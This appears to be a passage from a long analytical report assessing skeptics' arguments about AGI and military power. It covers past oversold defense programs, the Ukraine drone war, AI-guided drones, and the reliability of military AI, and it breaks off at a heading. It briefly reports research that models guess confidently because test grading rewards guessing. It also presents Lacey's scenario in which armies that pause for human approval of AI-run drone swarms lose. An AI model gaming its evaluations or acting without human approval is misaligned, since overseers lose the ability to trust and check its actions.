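General-purpose technologies are a reasonable reference class for AI, meaning a group of past cases that forecasters use to judge a new one. Their history gives good grounds to start by expecting slow adoption. They spread slowly for reasons that plainly apply to AI as well, such as money already spent on older equipment and the need to reorganize work. Someone who expects AGI to remake the economy in two years should be able to explain why those reasons would no longer apply.

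Evidence about how past technologies spread doesn't establish that AI is the same kind of technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because AI's early effects could be gradual whether it later turned out to be like electricity or unlike any earlier technology.

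The forecast also depends heavily on which past technologies AI is compared to. A forecaster who compares it to factory electricity would expect a delay of about forty years, while a comparison to smartphones would give less than ten years and one to the atomic bomb almost none. David and Wright worried that economists had listed so many inventions as general-purpose technologies, from the waterwheel to lasers, that the concept was getting out of hand. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David defended his comparison of computerization to electrification with evidence that the two had spread in similar ways. Skeptics would need to do the same for AI as more data comes in.

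Even a well-chosen class of past technologies is a poor basis for predicting a new technology's particular effects. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a follow-up guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, noting that AI companions and their harms took most observers by surprise.

This history can support the argument that AGI's effects would be slow, but it is little evidence that AGI is far away, because it concerns how long people take to use a technology that already exists. Good electric motors were available decades before most factories reorganized around them, and AI could likewise surpass people at most cognitive tasks long before most organizations changed how they work.

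## Earlier defense technologies that were oversold

Skeptics also cite some American defense technologies that did much less than their sponsors claimed, unlike electric motors, which worked as claimed but were adopted slowly by factories. They argue that the Pentagon has funded supposedly revolutionary technologies before, sometimes out of fear that a rival would develop them first, and ended up with a few useful components. The nearest precedent to AGI is a 1980s program that set out to build intelligent machines.

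### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worried that military computers could not handle unexpected situations. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), describes a radar in a recent conflict that was tracking four enemy aircraft approaching as a group. When the aircraft split up in four directions, the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all of them, and programmers took several days to fix the flaw. DARPA promised a new generation of computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason, which it would demonstrate in a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help run a naval battle group. It expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years.

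In *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, Roland and Shiman (2002) put total spending on the American program at just over $1 billion by 1993. They describe how Japan's announcement of its own intelligent-computer project alarmed Congress and gave American researchers an argument for funding. Japan never took the lead, and even some supporters of the American program later said that the Japanese had been on the wrong track from the start. Japan's announcement was poor evidence of its progress, though this doesn't mean that fears of a Chinese lead in AGI are wrong.

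Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never achieved machine intelligence. It did meet or exceed its goals for speech recognition and language, and the navy got two planning systems it found useful. They also report a claim that one logistics program helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI. The pilot's assistant got as far as a simulated cockpit. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a 1988 demonstration in which Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised on evasive action, but took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. The developers were counting on faster computers, which arrived, but the project ended before they had a version fit for combat.

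According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), DARPA wanted its self-driving vehicle to reach 80 km/h on roads by 1990. The vehicle averaged 3 km/h over a kilometer in 1985 and reached 20 km/h in 1987, after which the program turned mainly to cross-country driving. In 1991, a Carnegie Mellon University system developed too late for DARPA's vehicle drove at more than 80 km/h. It used a neural network, the kind of software behind today's AI, which had learned to steer by watching a person drive. Road speed was only part of what DARPA wanted, but anyone who concluded in 1990 that that target was decades away would have been proved wrong within a year.

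Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, which also suffered from budget cuts and constant turnover. But they think the main problem was that DARPA tried to schedule inventions. Apollo's engineers had to connect millions of parts that they had or knew how to make, while DARPA had to connect parts that nobody had invented yet. This is a good argument against a Manhattan Project for AGI if AGI still needs several unknown inventions. Aschenbrenner would deny that it does, since he expects more computing power and steady improvement of existing methods to be enough.

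In *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020), Salisbury, a scholar of defense research, used the program to warn the Pentagon against overpromising on grand AI projects. Her main technical point was that the program's AI worked only in carefully defined settings. A vision system for driving, for example, was of little use in a factory. That was a fair lesson in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, but it applies much less to today's models. The program's "expert systems" followed rules that programmers had drawn up with human experts, so each new job required new rules. A single language model can now write software, translate and answer legal questions, though today's models have other weaknesses.

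### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Ronald Reagan made a far larger promise in a speech on March 23, 1983, seven months before DARPA finished its plan. He proposed to look for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The US State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) was more careful, describing a research program to determine "whether and, if so, how" new technologies could contribute to that vision. The program could therefore have met its stated goal even by finding that the shield was impossible.

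GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, put spending on missile defense at $30.4 billion through fiscal 1993, but the planned shield still did not exist. In 1991 George H. W. Bush had narrowed the mission from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping a limited one. In 1993 the defense secretary announced the end of the "Star Wars era" and gave priority to protecting troops overseas from shorter-range missiles.

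Some of the reasons were technical. A separate GAO review from June 1993, also titled *Ballistic Missile Defense*, found that lasers and particle beams had advanced more slowly than expected, after an allocation of $4.9 billion. Software was another problem. DARPA had called missile defense an "extremely stressing" case, because machines would have to make almost all the decisions in a battle that nobody could predict. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, recalls warning readers of The Atlantic about this in 1985. Money and politics also played a part. Congress provided on average 29 percent less than the program requested, and the Soviet Union's collapse removed the original reason for the shield.

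Outsiders also had trouble finding out how well the technology worked. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) examined seven flight tests of experimental interceptors and found that officials had inaccurately described some of the results of four. For example, they wrongly claimed that one interceptor had shown it could distinguish its target from other objects. Cost estimates were also uncertain. GAO noted in 1991 that the system's estimated price had fallen from $145.7 billion to $55.3 billion in about two years, when planners added a plan for small orbiting interceptors. Planners made the lower estimate before any of the seven flights.

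The program did start work on THAAD, a system against shorter-range missiles. THAAD missed its target in its first six attempts, but it entered service in 2008 and has since shot down missiles in combat. Reagan's shield is still out of reach. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports on a May 2026 study by the Congressional Budget Office, which found that even at that price, a national missile defense could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

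The budget office's cost estimate casts some doubt on Aschenbrenner's expectation that superintelligence will produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He could object that the estimate covers only what people know how to build, which is true, but Reagan's supporters were also relying on technology that people did not yet know how to build.

### Future Combat Systems

In the late 1990s many American officers took up the idea of network-centric warfare, which held that forces joined by a fast network would see the enemy first and could beat larger or more heavily armed opponents. The Army tried to build a force around this idea with Future Combat Systems, the largest acquisition program it had ever planned. It launched the program in 2003 and hired Boeing to help define and develop it, as Francis (2009) told a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Acquisitions*. The Army wanted a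 family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles and other weapons on a single network. According to the Lexington Institute's *Future Combat System*, the crewed vehicles were supposed to be light enough for a C-130 transport plane to carry. The Army expected better information to make up for their thinner armor.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2007 review, reported that the Army's Future Combat Systems program had lacked firm requirements, mature technologies and a realistic cost estimate. In 2009 GAO judged that the Army was unlikely to stay within its $159 billion estimate. The Army had by then spent about 60 percent of its development money, with the most expensive work still ahead. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, canceled the program that year, partly because he thought its light vehicles did not reflect the lessons about armor from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Nextgov's *Future Combat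 Systems* (2009) reports that Francis, a GAO official, told senators that the problems had been apparent from the start.

*The Army's FCS Hangover* (2010) reports that the Army had spent $19.6 billion on Future Combat Systems by the end of 2009 and requested another $3 billion for 2010. The Army kept a few parts of the program, but in 2010 GAO criticized the Pentagon for starting to produce the first of them after acknowledging that they were "immature, unreliable, and not performing as required".

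This case may be the most useful of the four for thinking about what an army would do with AGI, though neither Salisbury nor Lindsay uses it. Much of the difficulty was in deciding what to build and getting the pieces to work together. A very capable AI could have written the network software faster, and it might have warned the Army about the armor, but GAO had already been giving the Army warnings for years.

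### Warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor

In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, warned that the United States could face a "cyber Pearl Harbor", with attackers derailing trains, contaminating water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. Others had used similar phrases since the early 1990s. Panetta was warning about an enemy rather than promising what a program would achieve, so there is no total cost to compare with a result. The Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion for cyber activities in fiscal 2025, but it would have needed much of that to protect its networks and spy on other countries, whether or not it expected a catastrophic attack.

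No cyberattack on the United States has come close to what Panetta described, but hackers have done a great deal of other damage. Chinese hackers stole the records of about 22 million people from the federal personnel office in a breach that the government discovered in 2015. A Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017 spread to companies around the world and cost them billions of dollars.

Lindsay, a current skeptic, has compared AGI to cyber war in print. He argues that people often exaggerate the threat of catastrophic cyber war and give too little attention to espionage, which is far more common. He calls this securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that it gains urgency, money or exemption from normal politics. He thinks the same is happening with AGI, and that defense contractors and acquisition offices benefit from fear that China will reach superintelligence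 first.

Lindsay is probably right about where most of the harm from hacking came from. But a warning is harder to judge than a promise, because it may prevent the attack by leading people to improve their defenses. Panetta also gave no date, so the years without such an attack since 2012 lower the odds of one but don't rule it out, and they are weaker evidence now that AI can do much of the hacking.

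### Doubtful programs that worked

In 1975, a skeptic could easily have listed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and the Global Positioning System (GPS) among the military technologies that might disappoint. The Air Force was reluctant to pay for a stealth prototype, in part because it wanted to protect the budget for its F-16 fighter. Around 1980 the Pentagon cut the budget for GPS and reduced the planned number of satellites from 24 to 18. The military reform movement, a group in Congress and the Pentagon, argued that the armed forces were buying weapons too complicated to work in battle.

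Precision weapons had already proved effective in Vietnam. American pilots failed to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in hundreds of missions between 1965 and 1968, then did so with laser-guided bombs in 1972. In the 1991 Gulf War, stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad without a loss, and ground troops used GPS to navigate the open desert. The American lead in that war, Aschenbrenner's favorite example of a decisive technological advantage, rested partly on programs that serious people had doubted.

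In 1997 Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon and its contractors had also overstated how well several of these weapons performed in the Gulf War. The weapons were still a large advance. A technology can therefore work even when its promoters exaggerate, which weakens any argument that it will fail because it is hyped.

### What the failures are evidence for

The four oversold cases are memorable largely because they disappointed people. A critic who picks cases for that reason will always find that hype came before failure, no matter how often it also came before success. Promoters pick successes and leave out failures; Roland and Shiman observe that DARPA's directors never mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's successes for Congress.

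A better test would take everything that officials called revolutionary in a given year, say 1983, and count how many of those technologies worked. Neither Salisbury nor Lindsay attempts this. Roland and Shiman offer a rough substitute, suggesting that DARPA may fail in 85 percent of its attempts. Suppose that is right, and that officials oversell all their projects because that is how they get funding. Then a project that was oversold still has a 15 percent chance of success. Overselling is evidence of failure only if officials do it more for the projects that fail. A 15 percent chance of AGI would also be high enough to support RAND's argument that the government should make modest plans, although applying DARPA's success rate to AGI is a stretch.

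The count would also depend on when someone did the scoring. By 1993, Strategic Computing had failed to produce machines that could reason and converse. Such machines are now common, so DARPA was wrong about the date and the method but right that they could be built. This example is less useful to skeptics who think AGI is impossible than to those who claim only that it will take longer than its promoters say.

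These programs differ from frontier AI most in who can check the results, which weakens the analogy. Strategic Computing, the missile shield and Future Combat Systems were promises to the Pentagon, which paid for the work and often judged the results itself. Frontier labs already sell their models to the public, and customers, academics and government institutes test those models. The labs may have commercial reasons to exaggerate, but they would find it hard to misdescribe a model's abilities for long the way missile defense officials misdescribed their flight tests.

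Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, though, and by most definitions AGI does not exist yet. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promoters place AGI's benefits so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them now. DARPA's plan, by contrast, could be checked against its target speeds and dates. The argument applies better to claims about a transformed civilization than to Altman's forecast of AGI within a presidential term, which has a deadline even though AGI has no agreed definition.

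The record of failures is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because tests of actual models are much more informative. It is more useful as evidence against claims about what AGI would do in war. Like Reagan's missile shield, Aschenbrenner's methods for disarming a nuclear power would all have to work the first time against an opponent trying to defeat them, and no customer or institute can test that in advance.

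## What the war in Ukraine shows about technology and victory

The war in Ukraine tests weapons against an opponent trying to defeat them. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both countries have built millions of drones, put AI on some of them and rushed to counter each other's latest models. Neither had won by December 2026. Skeptics see this as evidence that a technological lead over a capable enemy brings smaller and briefer gains than Aschenbrenner expects.

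### The drone war in late 2026

Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. In late 2023 Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, announced a plan to build about a million drones, and skeptics doubted it. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he was aiming for 20 million. In RBC-Ukraine's *This Year Ukraine Made 8–9 Million FPV Drones* (2026, in Ukrainian), Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave the estimate in the title, which is compatible with Zelensky's 10 million because it leaves out bombers, interceptors and winged drones. Ukrainian intelligence believed that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPVs in 2026. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026)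 reports that Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000.

Drones now cause most of the casualties. They accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded in September 2026, or about 70 percent, according to Ukrainian figures in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). Ukrainian officials check the drone strikes on video, but units have a reason to claim as many as they can because they earn points that they can exchange for equipment. Kirichenko (2025), in an article for the US Army War College, put the share at 70 to 80 percent a year earlier. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, gives a figure of 95 percent in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), but he was counting strikes, not casualties.

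Soldiers fight differently as a result. Firsov says that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 men early in the war and now have two to four. Drones threaten anything that moves within about 20 kilometers of the front, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

For a while, radio jamming was a good defense against drones. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew FPVs with a Ukrainian team for six months in late 2024 and early 2025, was left "a bit disillusioned", partly because jammers could easily break the link between pilot and drone. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, quotes his account and argues that AI has since largely solved the problem. Software can now steer a drone through the last part of its flight after the pilot loses contact. This software spread among short-range FPVs in 2025, and in 2026 to larger drones that attack supply convoys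 up to about 150 miles behind the front.

Drones can also avoid jamming by trailing a thin fiber-optic cable that connects them to the pilot without a radio signal. Fiber-optic drones rose from about 20 percent of the drones the Ukrainian National Guard uses to 70 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

The AI that both armies use on drones is mostly quite simple. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a pilot at a Ukrainian test site selects an old car as the target and lets go of the controls, and the drone flies itself to the car. The system takes over for the last 500 meters, using a neural network trained on combat footage to recognize vehicles and flying objects. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes it, told NPR that its AI was very different from the kind that runs in data centers,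 and compared his drones to calculators. He said that similar software can also choose a target by itself, but that his staff insist that people select the targets for their drones. Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### Cheap mass and quick countermeasures

Skeptics conclude that numbers and factories matter more than having the smartest system. In a 2024 Foreign Affairs article, Horowitz called the new combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass". Kirichenko reports that AI raised the accuracy of FPV drone strikes from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. A unit would then need 125 drones to get 100 hits, instead of 200 to 333, so the AI had roughly the same effect as multiplying the supply of drones by 1.6 to 2.7. By comparison, Ukraine's drone output in 2026 was about ten times what Zelensky had promised in 2023.

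By this estimate, mass contributed more, but the AI also contributed significantly. It was also cheap enough to put on a weapon that flies once. This is some of the best evidence for the priority claim, because the software that helped Ukraine was available, useful and nothing like AGI. It is weaker evidence that a much smarter system would add little, since Ukraine never had one to try.

Skeptics also point out how quickly each side counters the other's innovations. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes most of one example, the contest over Ukraine's cities in 2026. Russia was sending large numbers of slow, propeller-driven drones known as Shaheds, and in one week in May it launched 2,500 long-range drones. Ukraine responded with cheap interceptor drones, which had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russian launches then fell noticeably. But Russia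 was preparing jet-powered drones that were much harder to intercept, and it launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

In September, Russia launched 2,730 jet drones, and Ukraine shot down about 55 percent of them. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that the rate had reached 80 percent by December 6. Mykhailo Drapatyi, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, said the older Shaheds were no longer a problem because his forces stopped 95 to 100 percent of them. But Russia could still get as many jet drones through as in September by launching 2.25 times as many, and the number of drones aimed at Ukrainian cities has been growing fast. Zelensky said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026).

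Ukraine took about six months after the first large jet attacks to reach an 80 percent interception rate. That is fast by the standards of peacetime procurement, but it can still be too late for many people. In the meantime, the attacks helped make 2026 the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022.

The claim that every innovation meets a counter also applies more to particular models of drone than to drones in general. Jamming made ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drones less useful, and nets and interceptors stopped others, but drones still cause most of the casualties. An army that ignored drones in 2022 because it expected a counter soon would have made a serious mistake.

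### Weisiger's argument

Weisiger cites Ukraine as one piece of evidence for his broader argument, published in November 2025, that being first to AGI would bring only a limited advantage. AGI could make better or faster decisions than people, but he thinks war limits the value of both.

The first limit on better decisions comes from game theory. A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random, with set probabilities, so that an opponent can't predict the choice. Suppose a defender has two supply roads, one carrying 30 trucks a night and the other 10, and can guard only one of them. An attacker can strike one road a night and destroys every truck on it if it is unguarded. If the defender guards the busier road on three nights out of four, chosen at random, the attacker can expect to destroy 7.5 trucks a night whichever road it strikes. A superintelligent attacker would do no better than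 an average officer, because there is no pattern to find.

The mathematics is correct, but randomizing protects only against prediction. An AGI with good sensors might see which road the guards took, or it might think of an option the defender had not considered, such as attacking the depot where both roads begin. A large army also can't keep its plans random for long, because it has to move fuel and troops into place days ahead. The argument is therefore more convincing for a patrol or a missile launcher than for a major offensive.

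Weisiger writes that an AGI might find the best gamble available, but that the gamble could still fail. His historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany misled the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if French and British generals had realized this sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking force. Weisiger also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that enemies would look for and exploit.

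His second limit is the prepared defense. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AGI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Ukraine's record mostly supports him. Its 2023 counteroffensive stalled in Russian minefields, and both sides had known roughly where it would come. But in September 2022 Ukraine found a thinly held part of the front and retook most of the Kharkiv region within days. Superior planning can't do much against a defense that is strong everywhere, but few defenses are, and an AGI might be very good at finding the weak places.

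Weisiger argues that an AGI commanding fast drone swarms would still lose them quickly, because the enemy would concentrate on whatever was hurting it most. The army would need constant replacements, so factory output would limit what the AGI could do. Ukraine has this supply problem against jet drones. F-16s account for 40 percent of the jet drones Ukraine destroys, but Drapatyi says the country has trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for them. Ukraine's pilots know how to shoot down more drones but need more missiles, which better advice would not supply.

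Nuclear weapons limit what a battlefield victory could achieve. Weisiger assumes that they will remain easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. One warhead that got through could do intolerable damage, so hardly any leader would risk a disarming attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued similarly in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI can't bring total dominance as long as rivals can retaliate after an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, adds that even swarms of tiny drones sent to block missile launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads.

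Aschenbrenner disagrees with this assumption because he expects superintelligence to make finding easier than hiding. Weisiger doesn't prove him wrong, but the success rate Aschenbrenner needs is extremely high. Ukraine stops at least 95 percent of older Shahed drones after years of practice, and a defense with that success rate could still let 50 of 1,000 nuclear warheads through. But nuclear weapons don't deter every attack. Ukraine has none and has struck targets deep inside nuclear-armed Russia for years.

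Finally, Weisiger argues that military victory often fails to bring the political result the winner wanted. The United States had ample force in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it preferred. He thinks AGI propaganda would not solve this problem, because people who suspected that a message came from a foreign AI might resist harder.

He does expect advanced AI to be valuable, because it would widen the gap between modern armies and poorly prepared ones and make good defenses even harder to attack. But he thinks many of the benefits of speed would arrive well before AGI, so the step to AGI itself would matter less.

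### Cheaper prediction and scarcer judgment

Lindsay had made a related argument before the current debate about AGI. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) treat machine learning as a technology that makes statistical prediction cheaper. When one thing becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheap cars increased the demand for fuel. According to a Georgia Tech article on the paper, a decision requires data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment here means working out what to do given one's goals and values. Cheaper prediction therefore makes good data and sound judgment more valuable, and both are often scarce in war.

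Suppose software reports a 90 percent chance that a shape under some trees is an ammunition truck. Someone has to decide whether the truck is worth a drone, and whether to accept a 10 percent chance that it is an ambulance. If the software finds a thousand such shapes a day, people have to make that decision for each one. Ukraine handles some of these decisions through its points system, in which officials set how many points each kind of target is worth. It recently offered units five times as many points for downing jet drones.

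Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that armies that adopt AI will become more complicated and that enemies will attack their data and judgment. They predict uncertainty and organizational friction rather than rapid robotic wars and decisive shifts in power. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier version of the argument, they called human judgment a strategic liability as well as a strength.

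Their argument fits today's drones well, but it may not apply to AGI. A machine as good as people at most cognitive tasks would presumably be good at much of what they call judgment, so judgment would become less scarce too. People would be left to decide what the war is for and what they are willing to do to win it, which are important decisions but a small part of a staff officer's work.

### What a war without AGI can test

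Neither Russia nor Ukraine has AGI, so the war isn't a direct test of what AGI would do. Both armies also have broadly similar drones. Whether the war is a good comparison depends on how large a lead AGI would bring, which can't be inferred from this war or from the 1991 Gulf War. Ukraine would be the wrong comparison if the lead were like the American one in the Gulf War, while the Gulf War would be the wrong comparison if AGI brought only a somewhat better drone.

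Those who expect a large lead think AGI would invent weapons too fast for rivals to keep up. LawAI, a research institute, asks readers to imagine the Allies in World War II with tens of millions of Oppenheimers. It suggests that a country with AGI could put such minds to work on hypersonic missiles, fly millions of drones with the skill of an ace pilot, and use 100 million Alan Turings to attack its rivals' cyber defenses.

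This is a serious challenge to the argument about countermeasures, which assumes that both sides adapt at similar speeds. If one side always had its next weapon ready before the enemy had countered the last, it could keep its lead for the whole war even though every weapon had a counter. Some of the six months Ukraine took to deal with jet drones might have been avoidable. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the new drones. An AI might have predicted them, but the leaders would still have had to act on the prediction.

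The rest of the delay would be harder to remove. Ukraine had to refine its new interceptors, mass-produce them and build the infrastructure to use them. Russia's expansion depended on new assembly buildings in Tatarstan and on materials from China. AGI could help design factories and run them better, and robots might eventually do much of the building. But AGI would have to start with the machine tools, explosives and workers its country already had. This suggests that a few months' lead in AGI would do little for conventional forces, while a lead of several years could do much more.

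James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks production is not a major obstacle. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he notes that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, and argues that American industry could make hundreds of millions without AGI. He imagines a war that opens with thousands of AI-controlled drone swarms. Enemy defenses would reveal their positions by destroying the first few million drones, and the next few million would attack those defenses. The AI would rewrite its tactics as it fought, and an army that paused for human approval would lose.

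Lacey cites the American air campaign against Iran as evidence that AI already speeds up war. He writes that the targeting system Smart Maven, with Anthropic's Claude added, helped the US military carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The rate is impressive, but Iran was a much weaker opponent, and a count of strikes doesn't measure what they achieved.

Lacey also agrees with the skeptics more than his scenario suggests. He allows that AGI might be brittle in situations outside its training data. He thinks both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either wins, and soldiers would then have to take and hold ground. He also thinks officers will need to understand war more deeply than before, because they will have to put all their judgment into the orders they give the AI in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay could accept most of these points.

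Cyber operations are the hardest case for the skeptics, because an attacker can copy software at almost no cost and doesn't have to wait for a factory to produce it. Weisiger considers this the area where AGI would most plausibly outdo people. He responds that Russia has had every reason to use its best cyberattacks on Ukraine and still has not disabled the country. Russian hackers knocked out satellite modems as the invasion began, and in December 2023 they cut off Ukraine's largest mobile operator for days, but Ukraine recovered from both attacks. He adds that attackers have no reliable way into an air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks.

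Both points have limits. Russia's record is evidence about human hackers, and AI has become much better at hacking since Weisiger wrote. Air gaps are a strong protection, but more than fifteen years ago the Stuxnet malware crossed one, probably on a USB drive, and damaged Iranian centrifuges. The word "reliable" matters because an attacker would need to get into every system at once to disarm a nuclear power, but only a few to cause serious harm. Mass production may even make cyberattacks more useful, because thousands of drones that run the same software share its flaws.

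### Revolution or continuity

Observers disagree about whether drones have revolutionized war. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces retaking territory with air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming while risking fewer soldiers. *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in June that Ukraine had turned the war in its favor by revolutionizing the use of drones, even though Russia had more troops and American support had shrunk. Axe thinks AI-guided attacks on supply convoys "may prove to be a decisive development".

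The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the war looked much like earlier great-power wars, with results that depended on how well each side used cover, dispersal and depth against whatever weapons it faced. *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the London defense institute RUSI, applies similar reasoning to Ukraine's later recovery. It gives drones some of the credit for Russia's faltering attacks, but much more to Ukraine's better coordination of drones with infantry and artillery.

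The revolutionary reading is right that soldiers fight very differently than they did in 2022, with tanks kept hidden and assaults made by three men. But artillery probably caused most of the casualties in both world wars, so a weapon can do most of the killing without deciding who wins. Tucker's title was also premature, because Russian drones were still hitting Kyiv in December.

The cause of Ukraine's recovery in the spring of 2026 is harder to identify. If RUSI is right that coordination mattered most, the war supports Horowitz's view that armies gain more from reorganizing around a technology than from having it first. But the AI-guided convoy attacks also began that spring, and separating their effects from those of better coordination may take years of research.

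## What tests and incidents show about AI's reliability

The software on Ukraine's drones does one narrow job, and the pilots can usually see whether it worked. Frontier models do a much wider range of work, and much of it is harder to check. Some officials worried from the start that the military would trust these models too much. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Craig Martell told a military technology conference that he was "scared to death" of such tools. He said they write fluently and with authority, so people believe them even when they are wrong. Later that year he said some military uses would need "five nines", or correct answers 99.999 percent of the time.

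Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, was more relaxed. He told the Associated Press in May 2024 that people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend", who can be insightful and creative but also makes things up. Thousands of intelligence analysts were already using a CIA chatbot to summarize public information, and he wanted them to keep using such tools but expect mistakes. The advice is sensible but gets harder to follow as the tools become more reliable, because people tend to stop checking something that is nearly always right.

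Both men were talking about models that are now very old. The Pentagon has since become much more comfortable with the technology. In August 2026 it approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

### How models and their users go wrong

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as fluently as it would state something true. It produces text that is likely given its training and the user's request, which isn't always accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes part of the problem to how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that doesn't answer.

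Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail badly on inputs slightly different from those it handles well. Paul Scharre of CNAS gives an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers on a DARPA project spent several days training a camera system to detect Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it unnoticed. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. A frontier model would probably detect people walking under a box, because it has learned from far more than a few days of footage. But it will still have other blind spots, which an enemy may find before its users do.

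Automation bias is a problem with users, who accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even when they have evidence against it. Horowitz and Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were not soldiers, but the result suggests that a military that gives chatbots to everyone should expect many beginners to rely on them too much.

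### How reliable military AI would have to be

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have persuaded governments to accept much less reliability from AI than they demand of other dangerous technology. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

Khlaaf and West start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped invent formal risk analysis. Starr thought a society should first decide how much risk it would accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit equal to the ordinary risks of living, about 100 deaths a year for every million people. Engineers then had to show that a particular system stayed within the limit in a specific use. Khlaaf and West say that nobody has set such limits for AI, and that the labs use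 general tests of what a model can do instead. They compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

As an example of a proper limit, they use Safety Integrity Levels, which rate safety functions such as a valve that must close when pressure rises. The function can fail between one and ten times in every 100 demands at the lowest level, and between one and ten times in 100,000 at the highest. Martell's five nines would be at the strict end of the highest level.

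They also worry about using one AI system's output as another's input. They cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, and that the results could feed into other software that recommended targets. Such models handled Arabic less well than English. Another program used cell phone signals to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but it did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A mistranslation could put the wrong person on a target list, and an undercount of civilians could then make the strike look safer than it was.

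These skeptics make a persuasive argument about procedure. A high score on a general exam gives a commander little evidence about whether a model can read ships' manifests, so testing it on manifests should be required before anyone acts on its answers. Their technical claims have held up less well. They wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with models that have since proved theorems nobody had proved before. They also ran no tests of their own, so they can show that nobody had demonstrated enough reliability for military use, but not how far short the models fell.

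### The Chinese ship

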